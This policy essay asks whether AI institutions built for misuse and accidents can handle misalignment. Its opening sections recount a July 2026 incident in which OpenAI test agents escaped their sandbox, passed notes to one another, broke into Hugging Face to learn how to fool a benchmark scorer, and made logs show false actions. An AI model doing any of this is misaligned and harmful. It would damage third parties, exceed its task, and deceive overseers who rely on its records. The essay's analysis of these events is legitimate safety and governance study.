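# Using institutions built for AI misuse and accidents against misalignment

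## Misuse, accidents, misalignment and the institutions built so far

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have built a few institutions to deal with dangerous AI systems. Three US states have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents. Britain and the United States run public institutes that test new models. Officials have proposed that cloud companies, which rent out the computing power that large models need, check who their customers are. Developers and a few nonprofits employ people to test what a model can do before its release. The people who designed these measures were mostly concerned with people who use AI to do harm and products that go wrong. They planned less for misalignment, in which the system itself does something that nobody wanted. In July 2026, misalignment led to a large and unusually well-documented break-in.

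### Three sources of harm

Misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm on purpose. For example, someone might have a model find a way into a hospital's network and then demand a ransom. The model does what its user wants, and the user is the source of the problem.

An accident is unintended harm caused by an error, defect or faulty operation of an AI product. The usual example is a chatbot that gives dangerous advice and harms someone who follows it. By November 2026 at least eight US states were suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over harms to users, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*. Among other things, the states allege that ChatGPT gave adults dangerous medical advice.

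An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend, without an attacker directing it. For example, an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps on its own) might break into a computer system that nobody told it to enter.

The categories overlap. Some of the state lawsuits allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia. If training gave the model a tendency to please its user almost regardless of the consequences, the defect is in the system's goals, and the event is both an accident and a case of misalignment.

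The categories also don't settle who is to blame. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed talk of rogue AI. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that the attack was "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Both could be right, because calling the behavior misaligned only identifies where it came from, and a developer can be negligent about a misaligned system just as a carmaker can be negligent about brakes.

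### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a standardized test of how well a model finds and exploits software weaknesses. OpenAI (2026) wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that block hacking requests in its public products. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, from which they could reach only an internal service that supplied software packages. Most of the agents involved in what followed ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

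The trouble had started two months earlier. In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI traced it to a training run on May 8, when an agent with a task it could not complete without the internet tried and failed to get out through the package service. Within a week, other agents were leaving one another notes there. By late May, some had reached the internet and an internal team had noticed. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package service. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service, so they took it offline and added new restrictions. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' notes or see why they mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

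On July 8 agents got past the controls again and reached the internet. Over the following days they found publicly exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users. Between July 11 and July 13 they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to take over parts of the production systems that run its live service. They gained administrator access and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage to customers was small. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to hacking benchmarks.

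Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, using ordinary security monitoring. Its anomaly detection system, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from noise, flagged the compromise, and the company shut the intruder out. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face said that it had gone to law enforcement and that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack. The company did not know whose agents they were, but it interpreted the event as misuse, supposing that the "attacker" had either bypassed the restrictions on a commercial model or used a freely downloadable model with no restrictions.

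OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm about agents inside the company's systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. It contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on July 20 and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. The two companies realized they were probably looking at the same event, and OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

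Accounts differ on how much credit OpenAI's own monitoring deserves. The company wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face, days later. The dates in the technical report are consistent with both versions. OpenAI did have its own alarm, but it came six days after the attack had ended and concerned different activity. The two companies discovered the link to Hugging Face only when they compared their findings.

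OpenAI also brought in two outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered some 95% of the agents involved.

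Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, in order to fool it. OpenAI had written in July that the models were after the test's solutions, and Hugging Face's later forensic reconstruction, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, likewise described an attempt to steal the answers. Many of the test's tasks were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the benchmark, but within hours the agents had worked out how to produce a passing answer to any task, including the impossible ones. They held back because they believed the scorer would check how they had come by the answer, although OpenAI had set up the test without such a check. The agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. They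 joined in because they expected the results to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

This is the best account of motive so far, but it has real limits. The investigators took no payment and saw about 1,300 transcripts with the reasoning included. But OpenAI chose the dates under review, agreed the list of questions with them and could redact non-public information. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They said they could not rule out that it had misled them. Unfortunately, the agreed scope did not cover whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances, which may be the most important thing to know when judging the danger.

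### Why misalignment evidence is different

Misalignment evidence means observations that suggest misalignment, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Police forces and product regulators usually have more evidence because there is a victim, such as a householder who reports a burglary or a patient who falls ill from a bad drug.

Evidence of misalignment may not involve a victim. When an agent tried and failed to leave its sandbox on May 8, nobody outside OpenAI had grounds for complaint. The same was true of the first notes that agents left one another and of most of what happened in June. An institution that waits for complaints would have heard nothing until mid-July. These earlier signals were worth having because they came while there was still time to prevent the attack, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

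A misalignment incident may also have no attacker. For *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, what would have happened if a foreign state had done to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did. He said people would probably call it cyber-espionage, and an indictment or sanctions would eventually follow. Those responses all require a culprit who acted intentionally. Without one, investigators have to ask how a developer trained, tested and supervised its system, which takes different skills and records.

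The system may also never have reached the public. Developers use their own models internally, including unreleased ones, and this internal deployment often involves the most capable models with the fewest restrictions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call the July attack the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public. They expect a growing gap between the models companies run internally and those they sell. A regulator that examines models only when they go on sale would have missed the research model, which OpenAI had no plans to sell.

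That leaves the developer holding most of the records, and often all of them. Hugging Face was an exception because it had its own logs, from which it recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. It could reconstruct the break-in from those logs but could not identify the model, and it inferred a different motive from the one METR and Redwood found in transcripts that only OpenAI had. When an incident has no victim, outsiders don't have even the logs. California's complaint, as IBTimes UK reported it, alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents while telling investigators of more than 80. No court has tested that claim, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. Still, if the figures are roughly right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents at a company that had been more open than most. When KQED reported in July, OpenAI and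 Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed any failure to contain a model. The other developers' silence is weak evidence that they had no such failures.

Even the developer's records may be unreliable, because the system under investigation can tamper with them, a problem that investigators of faulty products do not normally face. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the log show one action while it carried out another. All the cases they caught were small trials aimed at the test's scorer, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

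### Four kinds of institution

Incident reporting laws require developers to tell the government when something has gone badly wrong. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and gives the largest developers 15 days to notify the state's emergency services office of a "critical safety incident". Laws in New York and Illinois define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena say the purpose is to inform governments, which understand the technology and its risks far less well than companies do. Lawmakers were mainly concerned with severe harm, and three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual injury, death or damage. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer, so the laws cover some misalignment, though Arnold and Llerena doubt that the laws covered the July attack.

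The best-known government institutes that test AI models are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a center in the US Commerce Department. Both began as an "AI Safety Institute". The British one took its present name in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI by October 2026. Much of their published work consists of capability tests, which measure what a model can do when someone pushes it to do it. In its July statement, for example, OpenAI cited UK AISI's finding that models can increasingly sustain long, multi-step hacking operations. These tests suit a government that wants to know what a criminal or hostile state could do with a new model, but they don't measure what the model would do unprompted.

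Cloud customer checks are a form of know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a term from banking. These rules require a company to verify who its customers are, and some versions also require it to report suspicious or large-scale use. For cloud providers, they are meant to catch a person or government that rents computing power under a false name to launch attacks or secretly train a dangerous model. This approach depends on the customer having something to hide. In July, the agents started in OpenAI's own research environment. They hijacked software that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running there, but that customer was a bystander, so checking their identity would not have helped.

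Private evaluation capacity consists of testing teams inside developers and at outside organizations such as METR. Developers set up their teams largely to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, which for cyber abilities again means asking what users might do with the model. The outside groups come closer to studying misalignment. Some months before the July attack, METR reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR has since set out what a proper investigation would examine: which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, but its staff had only six days at OpenAI, by invitation.

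An institution built for one problem can still help with another. Hugging Face's security monitoring was there to catch intruders, and it caught agents that no human had sent. Other protections made things worse. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a company under attack from the attacker. Hugging Face had to run a freely downloadable model on its own machines. The test that started the incident was also a precaution. OpenAI had turned off its safeguards to find out how much protection its models would need against dangerous use. When evidence of misalignment appears, do the institutions built for misuse and accidents help, do nothing, or get in the way?

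## Path dependence, lock-in and institutional reuse

Economists and political scientists studied how an institution's origin limits its later use long before anyone tested AI agents. Their main concept is path dependence, in which early choices become increasingly hard to change. Path dependence can lead to lock-in, where an institution keeps its original purpose even though another would now be better. The two are easy to confuse. A change can be hard and still worth making, and an institution that keeps its original purpose is not locked in if that purpose is still the best one.

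### Increasing returns

The standard example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Latham Sholes spent six years trying to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He rearranged the keys by trial and error, and mechanics at Remington, which took over production in 1873, finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival makers were soon selling typewriters without these arms, some with a more sensible arrangement of keys, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

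David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Businesses wanted machines that trained typists could already use, and people learning to type wanted the layout that most offices had, so each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. Manufacturers could also change a keyboard cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

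Economists say an option has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modeled a choice between technologies that improve as they gain users. He showed that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge it.

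Arthur traced increasing returns to four sources, and Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that all four also operate on public institutions. The first is set-up cost, because a regulator that has already paid for a laboratory gets more from using it again than from starting on something else. The second is learning, because staff get better at what they do repeatedly. The third is coordination, which matters when an arrangement is worth more because others share it. California, New York and Illinois, for example, now define a "critical safety incident" identically, so a state that changed its definition alone would force developers to run a second reporting procedure. The fourth is adaptive expectations, where people back the option they expect to win and so help it win. A company that expects a reporting rule to last will hire people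 to comply with it, who then have a reason to want it kept.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, a simple mathematical model, shows why early events matter so much. A large urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full.

Before the first draw, the expected final share of red is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one white, and the expected final share of red rises to 2/3. This follows because a draw never changes the share that one should expect on average. Suppose the urn holds *n* balls, of which *r* are red. The next ball is red with probability *r/n*, which brings the share of red to (*r*+1)/(*n*+1). Otherwise the share falls to *r*/(*n*+1). The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is

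(*r/n*) × (*r*+1)/(*n*+1) + (1 − *r/n*) × *r*/(*n*+1) = *r/n*

So the best forecast of the final share is always the current share, which one draw has just moved from 1/2 to 2/3.

If the urn instead starts with 50 red balls and 50 white, a first red draw raises the expected final share of red only to 51/101, or about 50.5%. That is a shift of half a percentage point, compared with 17 points in the small urn. The chance that red ends up in the majority rises from 50% to about 54%, compared with 75% in the small urn.

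Corrections also get harder as the urn grows. After the first red draw in the small urn, adding one white ball would restore even odds. Once the urn held 200 red balls and 100 white, it would take 100 more white balls.

The urn model can show that history matters, but not that history produced a bad result, because red is no better than white. Each run also settles at a stable mixture of colors, and complete dominance would require stronger feedback. David cites a theorem by Arthur and colleagues that when increasing returns have no upper bound, one color's share is certain to approach 100%, although nobody can predict which color.

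The model's most important omission here is deliberate redesign, since nobody in it can choose to remove red balls from the urn. Governments sometimes do make such corrections. Pierson's example is the British government's shift to metric units, which he thinks would have been difficult or impossible to organize through a market. He cautions against reading too much into this case, because the switch was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move at the same time. When switching is expensive, he sees much less reason to expect governments to be willing or able to do it.

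### Why politics is especially prone to it

Pierson thinks increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets and often harder to reverse. Part of his argument is about power, which is not among Arthur's four sources of increasing returns. People who hold authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their favor, so a small early advantage can grow until opponents stop contesting it openly.

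Public institutions are also harder to leave than firms. An employee with a bad boss can look for another job, but a law binds even the people who dislike it, and a badly run agency seldom has a competitor that could take its customers. Failure is harder to see, too, because an agency may have no measure of performance as clear as a firm's prices and profits. Even when people agree that an agency is doing badly, they may not be able to tell which part is at fault.

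Elections also discourage politicians from redirecting institutions, because the drawbacks come immediately while the benefits usually arrive later and go to somebody else. Pierson quotes a remark attributed to David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010". He was referring to the long-term financing of Social Security, the US public pension system. Politicians also deliberately make institutions hard to change. If they expect rivals to win office, they may give an agency rules so rigid that even they can't easily change it.

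As evidence that organizations persist, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's work on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. These figures show that many of the associations lasted, but not why. An association might have lasted because it was hard to leave, or because its members still liked it.

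### Does path dependence explain too much?

The main criticism is based on that gap. If every long-lived institution counts as an example of path dependence, the concept explains very little. Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that the concept had come to cover almost any process in which someone could find or claim evidence of increasing returns.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made the sharpest version of the case, which Pierson sets out and answers. They argue that if an early choice turned out badly but nobody at the time could have known better, the mistake was unavoidable, so it makes no sense to call the result inefficient. They count only "remediable" path dependence as important, where a feasible improvement exists or once existed. They also think markets make such cases rare, because anyone who sees that a neglected option is better in the long run can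 make money by investing in it.

Economists have long disputed whether QWERTY is an example of lock-in. David relied partly on wartime US Navy experiments, in which the gains from a rival keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. If that were generally true, it is odd that so few employers retrained their typists, though David's answer is that a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm. Later experiments favored the skeptics. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used laboratory markets to test how likely people were to stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did. A laboratory can't reproduce decades of accumulated training, so this doesn't rule out lock-in, but it is a reason to doubt claims that lock-in happens easily.

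The historical evidence suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay used probability theory to test stories about the keyboard's origins and found strong support for the claim that specific historical circumstances shaped its development. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), he found that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

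Pierson's first reply to Liebowitz and Margolis is that a mistake nobody could have avoided still helps explain why the world looks as it does. This is reasonable for a historian, but he concedes that remediability is probably the right standard for policy. Someone deciding what to do with an existing agency needs to know whether a better arrangement is feasible now. His stronger reply is that their market remedy hardly exists in politics, where nobody can patent a better regulator or raise venture capital to replace the current one.

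I find no fault in that second reply, but it only removes a reason to doubt lock-in and doesn't show that any particular institution is locked in.

Showing that an institution is locked in requires identifying what made switching harder and a better use that was feasible. By this standard, it is hard to tell whether the AI institutions are locked in. Most date from 2023 or later, so they are still early in any path-dependent process, and a narrow focus on misuse in 2026 may only reflect what their founders wanted.

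Some political scientists object that the theory makes stability look automatic. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen argue that institutions last only while people keep mobilizing support for them. They cite Dan Slater, who attributes Suharto's long rule in Indonesia to the active building of different coalitions over time rather than to self-reinforcing power. In the introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen argue that scholars tend to understate change by treating every reform as a minor adjustment that keeps the old system going.

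### Four ways institutions change

Streeck and Thelen's alternative was to classify the ways in which institutions change gradually, and Mahoney and Thelen refined the scheme into four types.

Displacement means removing existing rules and introducing new ones. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow. In China and Cuba, market institutions developed in competition with state-controlled ones and drew people away from them.

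Layering means adding new rules or units on top of an existing institution. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private pensions. Conservatives hoped the addition would gradually shift the balance toward private pensions.

Drift occurs when rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world has changed. As Japanese voters moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party neglected to reallocate parliamentary seats, so rural votes came to count for more.

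Conversion means turning an existing institution to a new purpose without replacing its formal rules. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission, but new leaders gradually redirected it toward serving the wider community as society became more secular.

Galvin and Hacker, who study policy drift, note that it often overlaps with conversion, because officials may respond to changed circumstances by reinterpreting an ambiguous rule.

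Mahoney and Thelen, adapting earlier work by Jacob Hacker, predict the type of institutional change from whether defenders of the existing arrangement can block change and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders are weak** | Displacement | Conversion |

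Conversion needs rules vague enough to be reinterpreted, officials or judges with the discretion to reinterpret them, and defenders of the old purpose who are too weak to stop them. For example, the US Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce "among the several states", and that clause served as a legal basis for labor rights in the 1930s and civil rights laws in the 1960s.

The history of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a US agency that Congress created in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, complicates the last condition. Opponents were strong enough to make the law very weak, but the officials who enforced it worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts read the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. The opponents had power in Congress but evidently much less over enforcement. The condition therefore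 seems to depend on whether defenders are weak when officials and courts apply the rule.

Vague rules can also help people they were not meant to help. In 1981 a Socialist government in France passed laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to promote company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and collective bargaining grew weaker. A loosely worded AI law might be interpreted to cover misalignment, but developers would probably also interpret it to suit themselves.

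### The scaffolding effect

A feature designed to guard against one danger sometimes protects against another. Franklin Roosevelt had workers pay contributions into Social Security partly so that populist politicians could not expand it recklessly. Alan Jacobs found, in a study that Mahoney and Thelen discuss, that decades later the same feature helped protect the program from conservatives who wanted to cut it.

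The scaffolding effect is how much the staff, legal powers, access or routines built for one problem help in tackling another. It is the difference between how well people handle the new problem with the old institution and how well they would have handled it without. This difference can be negative. It doesn't measure how the old institution compares with a new one designed for the purpose, which might do better still. Five assets can carry over, some better than others.

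Legal powers, such as the power to demand records or compel a report, extend only as far as their wording and the courts allow. Within those limits, they are hard to replace. METR needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate the July attack, but an agency with the power to demand records would not have needed one. Having these powers is not enough if officials don't use them. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of American workplace safety law, which has had very different results under different presidents depending on how vigorously officials enforced it.

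Staff can reuse their skills when the new problem calls for similar methods. Security analysts can reconstruct a break-in from logs whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent, as Hugging Face did in July. Explaining a model's behavior takes other skills, such as interpreting its written reasoning, and knowledge of how its developer trained it.

Access and relationships include contacts who will answer a call, agreements to see confidential material and the trust that leads people to volunteer information. They take years to build, so they are valuable to inherit, but they may depend on the institution's original purpose. A developer that gladly lets a government tester check whether criminals could misuse its model might be less open about its own failures to control it.

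Routines are procedures that people follow without deciding afresh each time, such as monitoring, alarms and rules for whom to notify. They work quickly, but they can carry over to a new setting without the judgment needed to use them. For example, OpenAI's June alarm went off as it should have, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the test run. Routines can also do harm there, as when safety filters hampered Hugging Face's analysis.

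Money can pay for any of the other assets, but legislators often restrict it to a named threat, and an agency may lose it when concern about that threat fades. It also can't buy experience or trust at short notice, so a budget increase after an incident is a poor substitute for people who already know the work.

Most of the assets that make an institution useful for a second problem also tie it to the first. Pierson lists specialized skills and relationships among the investments that make people reluctant to leave an established arrangement.

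## How agencies fit new problems into existing missions

An agency usually starts by treating a new problem like one it already knows. Hugging Face's security team did this in July, when it found an intruder in its systems and reasonably assumed that a person was behind it. The company learned otherwise within days, but an agency can misread a problem for decades, even with capable staff and plenty of money. Researchers who study organizations have described several ways this happens.

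### Critical tasks and the sense of mission

The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued in *Bureaucracy* that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, the work it must do well to cope with its central problem. When most of the staff share and believe in that culture, the agency has what Wilson called a sense of mission.

Front-line staff, whom Wilson called "operators", do the most to shape an agency's culture. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), they define it through what they do, how they do it and what they pass on to others. So a director can announce a new priority and change very little if inspectors keep making the same inspections.

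A sense of mission makes people work hard at the critical task and resent other work. Wilson's examples include the US Social Security Administration, according to a review of the book by davekasten, a policy consultant, on the forum LessWrong. Its staff were so committed to paying pensions that they cheered when their offices began opening on nights and weekends. Then the agency had to run disability benefits, and staff who had been helping pensioners had to judge whether applicants qualified. The agency missed deadlines, morale collapsed and disputes with Congress dragged on.

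Some agencies even turn down money. The FBI did not want funding for narcotics investigations, because agents could not solve drug trafficking the way they could solve a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

An agency can also accept a task as part of its mission and still neglect it. Inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, concentrated on safety violations that were easy to identify and write up. They paid less attention to health hazards, which mattered more but were difficult to measure. An AI agency responsible for both misuse and misalignment could similarly neglect misalignment, since it is easier to show that a model can write hacking code than to show what it would do unsupervised.

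Wilson's evidence is a collection of cases, and he had "grave doubts" that a worthwhile theory of organizations would ever exist. As davekasten notes, some of the agencies Wilson praised, including the FBI and the Army Corps of Engineers, had very different reputations a decade later. The cases show that an agency's existing mission can crowd out a new task, but they don't show how often this happens.

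### Routines, and solutions that look for problems

Wilson's account depends on what staff care about, but Richard Cyert and James March proposed a mechanism in 1963 that works even if staff have no preference. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) summarizes their idea that people in organizations mostly match procedures to situations and only sometimes calculate which action would be best. When a report comes in, an official looks for a procedure that fits. If none does, the official may use the nearest one or set the report aside.

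Targets make this worse. Organizations look for new procedures mainly when they fall short of a target, so an agency that meets all its targets has little reason to ask what those targets leave out. Replacing the director may not help, because routines can survive a large turnover of staff.

*Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, gives an example. Soviet crews were supposed to install missiles in Cuba secretly, but they laid out the sites as they did at home and at first did not camouflage them. American analysts recognized the layout in aerial photographs. Allison argued that the crews were following their standard procedure for building a missile site, even though the plan depended on secrecy.

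People can also start with a solution and look for a problem to attach it to. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organizations as containing "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". For example, officials who had spent years promoting customer checks for cloud companies might propose them again after the July attack, although such checks would not have stopped it.

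The garbage can model applies to organizations with unclear goals, methods their members don't fully understand, and people who come and go. Cohen and his colleagues had universities in mind. An inspection agency with a settled rulebook doesn't fit the model well, but a new AI agency might.

### The competency trap

Even an agency that tries a better method may give it up too soon. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. An organization that gets good results from an inferior procedure keeps using it, and never gets enough practice with a superior one to make the switch rewarding. This is the same process of increasing returns described in the previous section, but within a single organization.

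Suppose an agency's old method yields 8 units of benefit every time. A new method yields 4 the first time and 1 more with each use, up to 12.

| Use | Old method, total so far | New method, this use | New method, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 32 | 7 | 22 |
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 30 |
| 6 | 48 | 9 | 39 |
| 7 | 56 | 10 | 49 |
| 8 | 64 | 11 | 60 |
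| 9 | 72 | 12 | 72 |
| 10 | 80 | 12 | 84 |

The new method does worse than the old one on each of the first four uses and equals it on the fifth. Its total matches the old method's at the ninth use and is higher from the tenth. An agency that uses the method once a year and reviews it annually will see four bad years in a row, and would never switch if it judged each year by itself. The new method's total will not be higher until after even a two-term president has left office.

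The agency's caution is reasonable, though, because a method that stopped improving at 7 would produce the same results over the first four uses, and the agency would be right to drop it. To tell the two methods apart, someone has to know why the early results are poor.

How long the trap lasts depends on how fast people learn. If the new method gained 2 with each use, the totals would be equal after the fifth use. The example also leaves out that practice usually improves the old method. If the old method yielded 9 each time, the totals would not be equal until the twelfth use. Levitt and March add that an organization that chooses between methods quickly is more likely to settle on the wrong one. They also say that organizations tend to abandon the old method anyway if the new one has enough additional potential.

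Competition seldom forces an agency to change this pattern. In a discussion of intelligence agencies, the US National Academies observe that policymakers usually respond to a failure by creating another agency and leaving the existing ones in place.

### Blast and fire in American nuclear planning

Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) examines a case in which these mechanisms may have operated for half a century. American planners learned to predict very well what a nuclear weapon would destroy by blast, the wave of pressure and wind from the explosion, but they left fire out of their damage calculations. The heat from a nuclear explosion is enough to set a city alight, and the separate fires can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm.

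*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) presents declassified documents on the case and summarizes Eden's main example. If a 300-kiloton weapon, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploded 1,500 feet above the Pentagon, the blast would crush the building and knock down others nearby. Within tens of minutes, fire would cover a much larger area of 40 to 65 square miles. Eden's "very conservative estimate" was that firestorms double the damage from modern nuclear weapons.

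The Air Force had a doctrine of precision bombing, and its planners wanted to know how much force would wreck a given structure. After the war, American survey teams measured blast damage in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The physicist Harold Brode (2005) recalls in *Book Review on Fire* that the teams expressed annoyance in some of their reports that fire damage got in the way. By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence analysts had a scoring system, the Vulnerability Number, that predicted blast damage quite accurately. Engineers who understood how structures respond to force helped develop the method, but no comparable experts on fire did. Before a nuclear test in March 1953, staff made a house highly fire-resistant so they could measure the blast more cleanly.

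Senior officials objected to leaving fire out of the damage estimates. In late 1960, just after the United States drew up its first comprehensive nuclear war plan, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his senior officers that there would certainly be many firestorms. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates worried that counting only blast made the military ask for too many weapons, and President Eisenhower's science adviser complained to the president that the planners had neglected fire. But the administration was about to leave office. In June 1961 the planning staff concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur" and kept calculating only blast damage.

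Brode took up the problem in the late 1970s. In 1983 he and Richard Small reported that predictions of fire damage could be as reliable as predictions of blast damage, and during the 1980s Brode and his colleagues developed a method that planners could have used. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled further research. "To my mind, fire is gravy," he said. He thought it only made an attack worse, so nobody needed to measure it. Some work continued, including a guide to nuclear fire that Brode wrote for a Defense Department agency in 2000, which is among the papers collected by the Nautilus Institute.

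#### Eden's explanation

Eden attributes the omission to an organizational frame. In her definition, quoted by the historian of technology Thomas Hughes, a frame determines what an organization counts as a problem, how it represents the problem, which strategies it uses and what limits it puts on solutions. Air Force planners had a "blast frame". Eden (2006) explains in *Response to My Critics* that an organization's history and goals determine which experts it recruits, and their knowledge becomes part of its routines. Planners who wanted to predict blast hired experts in blast, who designed tests to measure it, and this made blast even easier to predict compared with fire.

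In a 2005 letter, Eden wrote that she had argued "vigorously" against the idea that the Air Force ignored fire because of organizational interests, such as justifying the purchase of more weapons. She also considered whether officers found fire too horrible to think about or feared the public's reaction, but she found no particular sensitivity about it.

#### Was fire simply too hard to predict?

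The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005), reviewing the book in *Physics Today*, offered a simpler explanation, that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires until the 1980s and that ordinary government inertia accounted for the rest. In a later letter, he added that the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests had ruled out further large-scale experiments. He also apologized for misstating the size and height of the explosion in Eden's example, but his main argument doesn't depend on those figures.

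Fire really was hard to predict, and that probably explains much of what happened in the 1950s. But it was hard partly because planners had put so little effort into predicting it. Brode, who spent the first few decades of his career on blast, agrees with Eden that the same effort on fire might have changed the earliest targeting plans. He is defending his own method, so his view deserves somewhat less weight.

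Zimmerman's explanation works less well for the years after 1983, when a method was available. According to passages he quotes from Eden's book, the planners kept putting off a decision for another year and asking for more work. Colley still thought fire was unpredictable, but he also thought an attack was devastating enough without it. That second reason would justify leaving fire out of a description of the damage, but planners also used the estimates to work out how many weapons they needed. Leaving fire out of that calculation meant treating its effect as zero, although the planning staff's 1961 study accepted that firestorms could occur.

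Eden's case has weaknesses too. A separate group of fire researchers believed nobody could predict firestorms. Eden writes that she used her best judgment in treating the scientific question as settled, but admits the physics could turn out otherwise. She also could not establish how British and Soviet planners had dealt with fire. If they left it out as well, despite their different histories and experts, Zimmerman's explanation would look better than hers.

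### Agencies that did take on new problems

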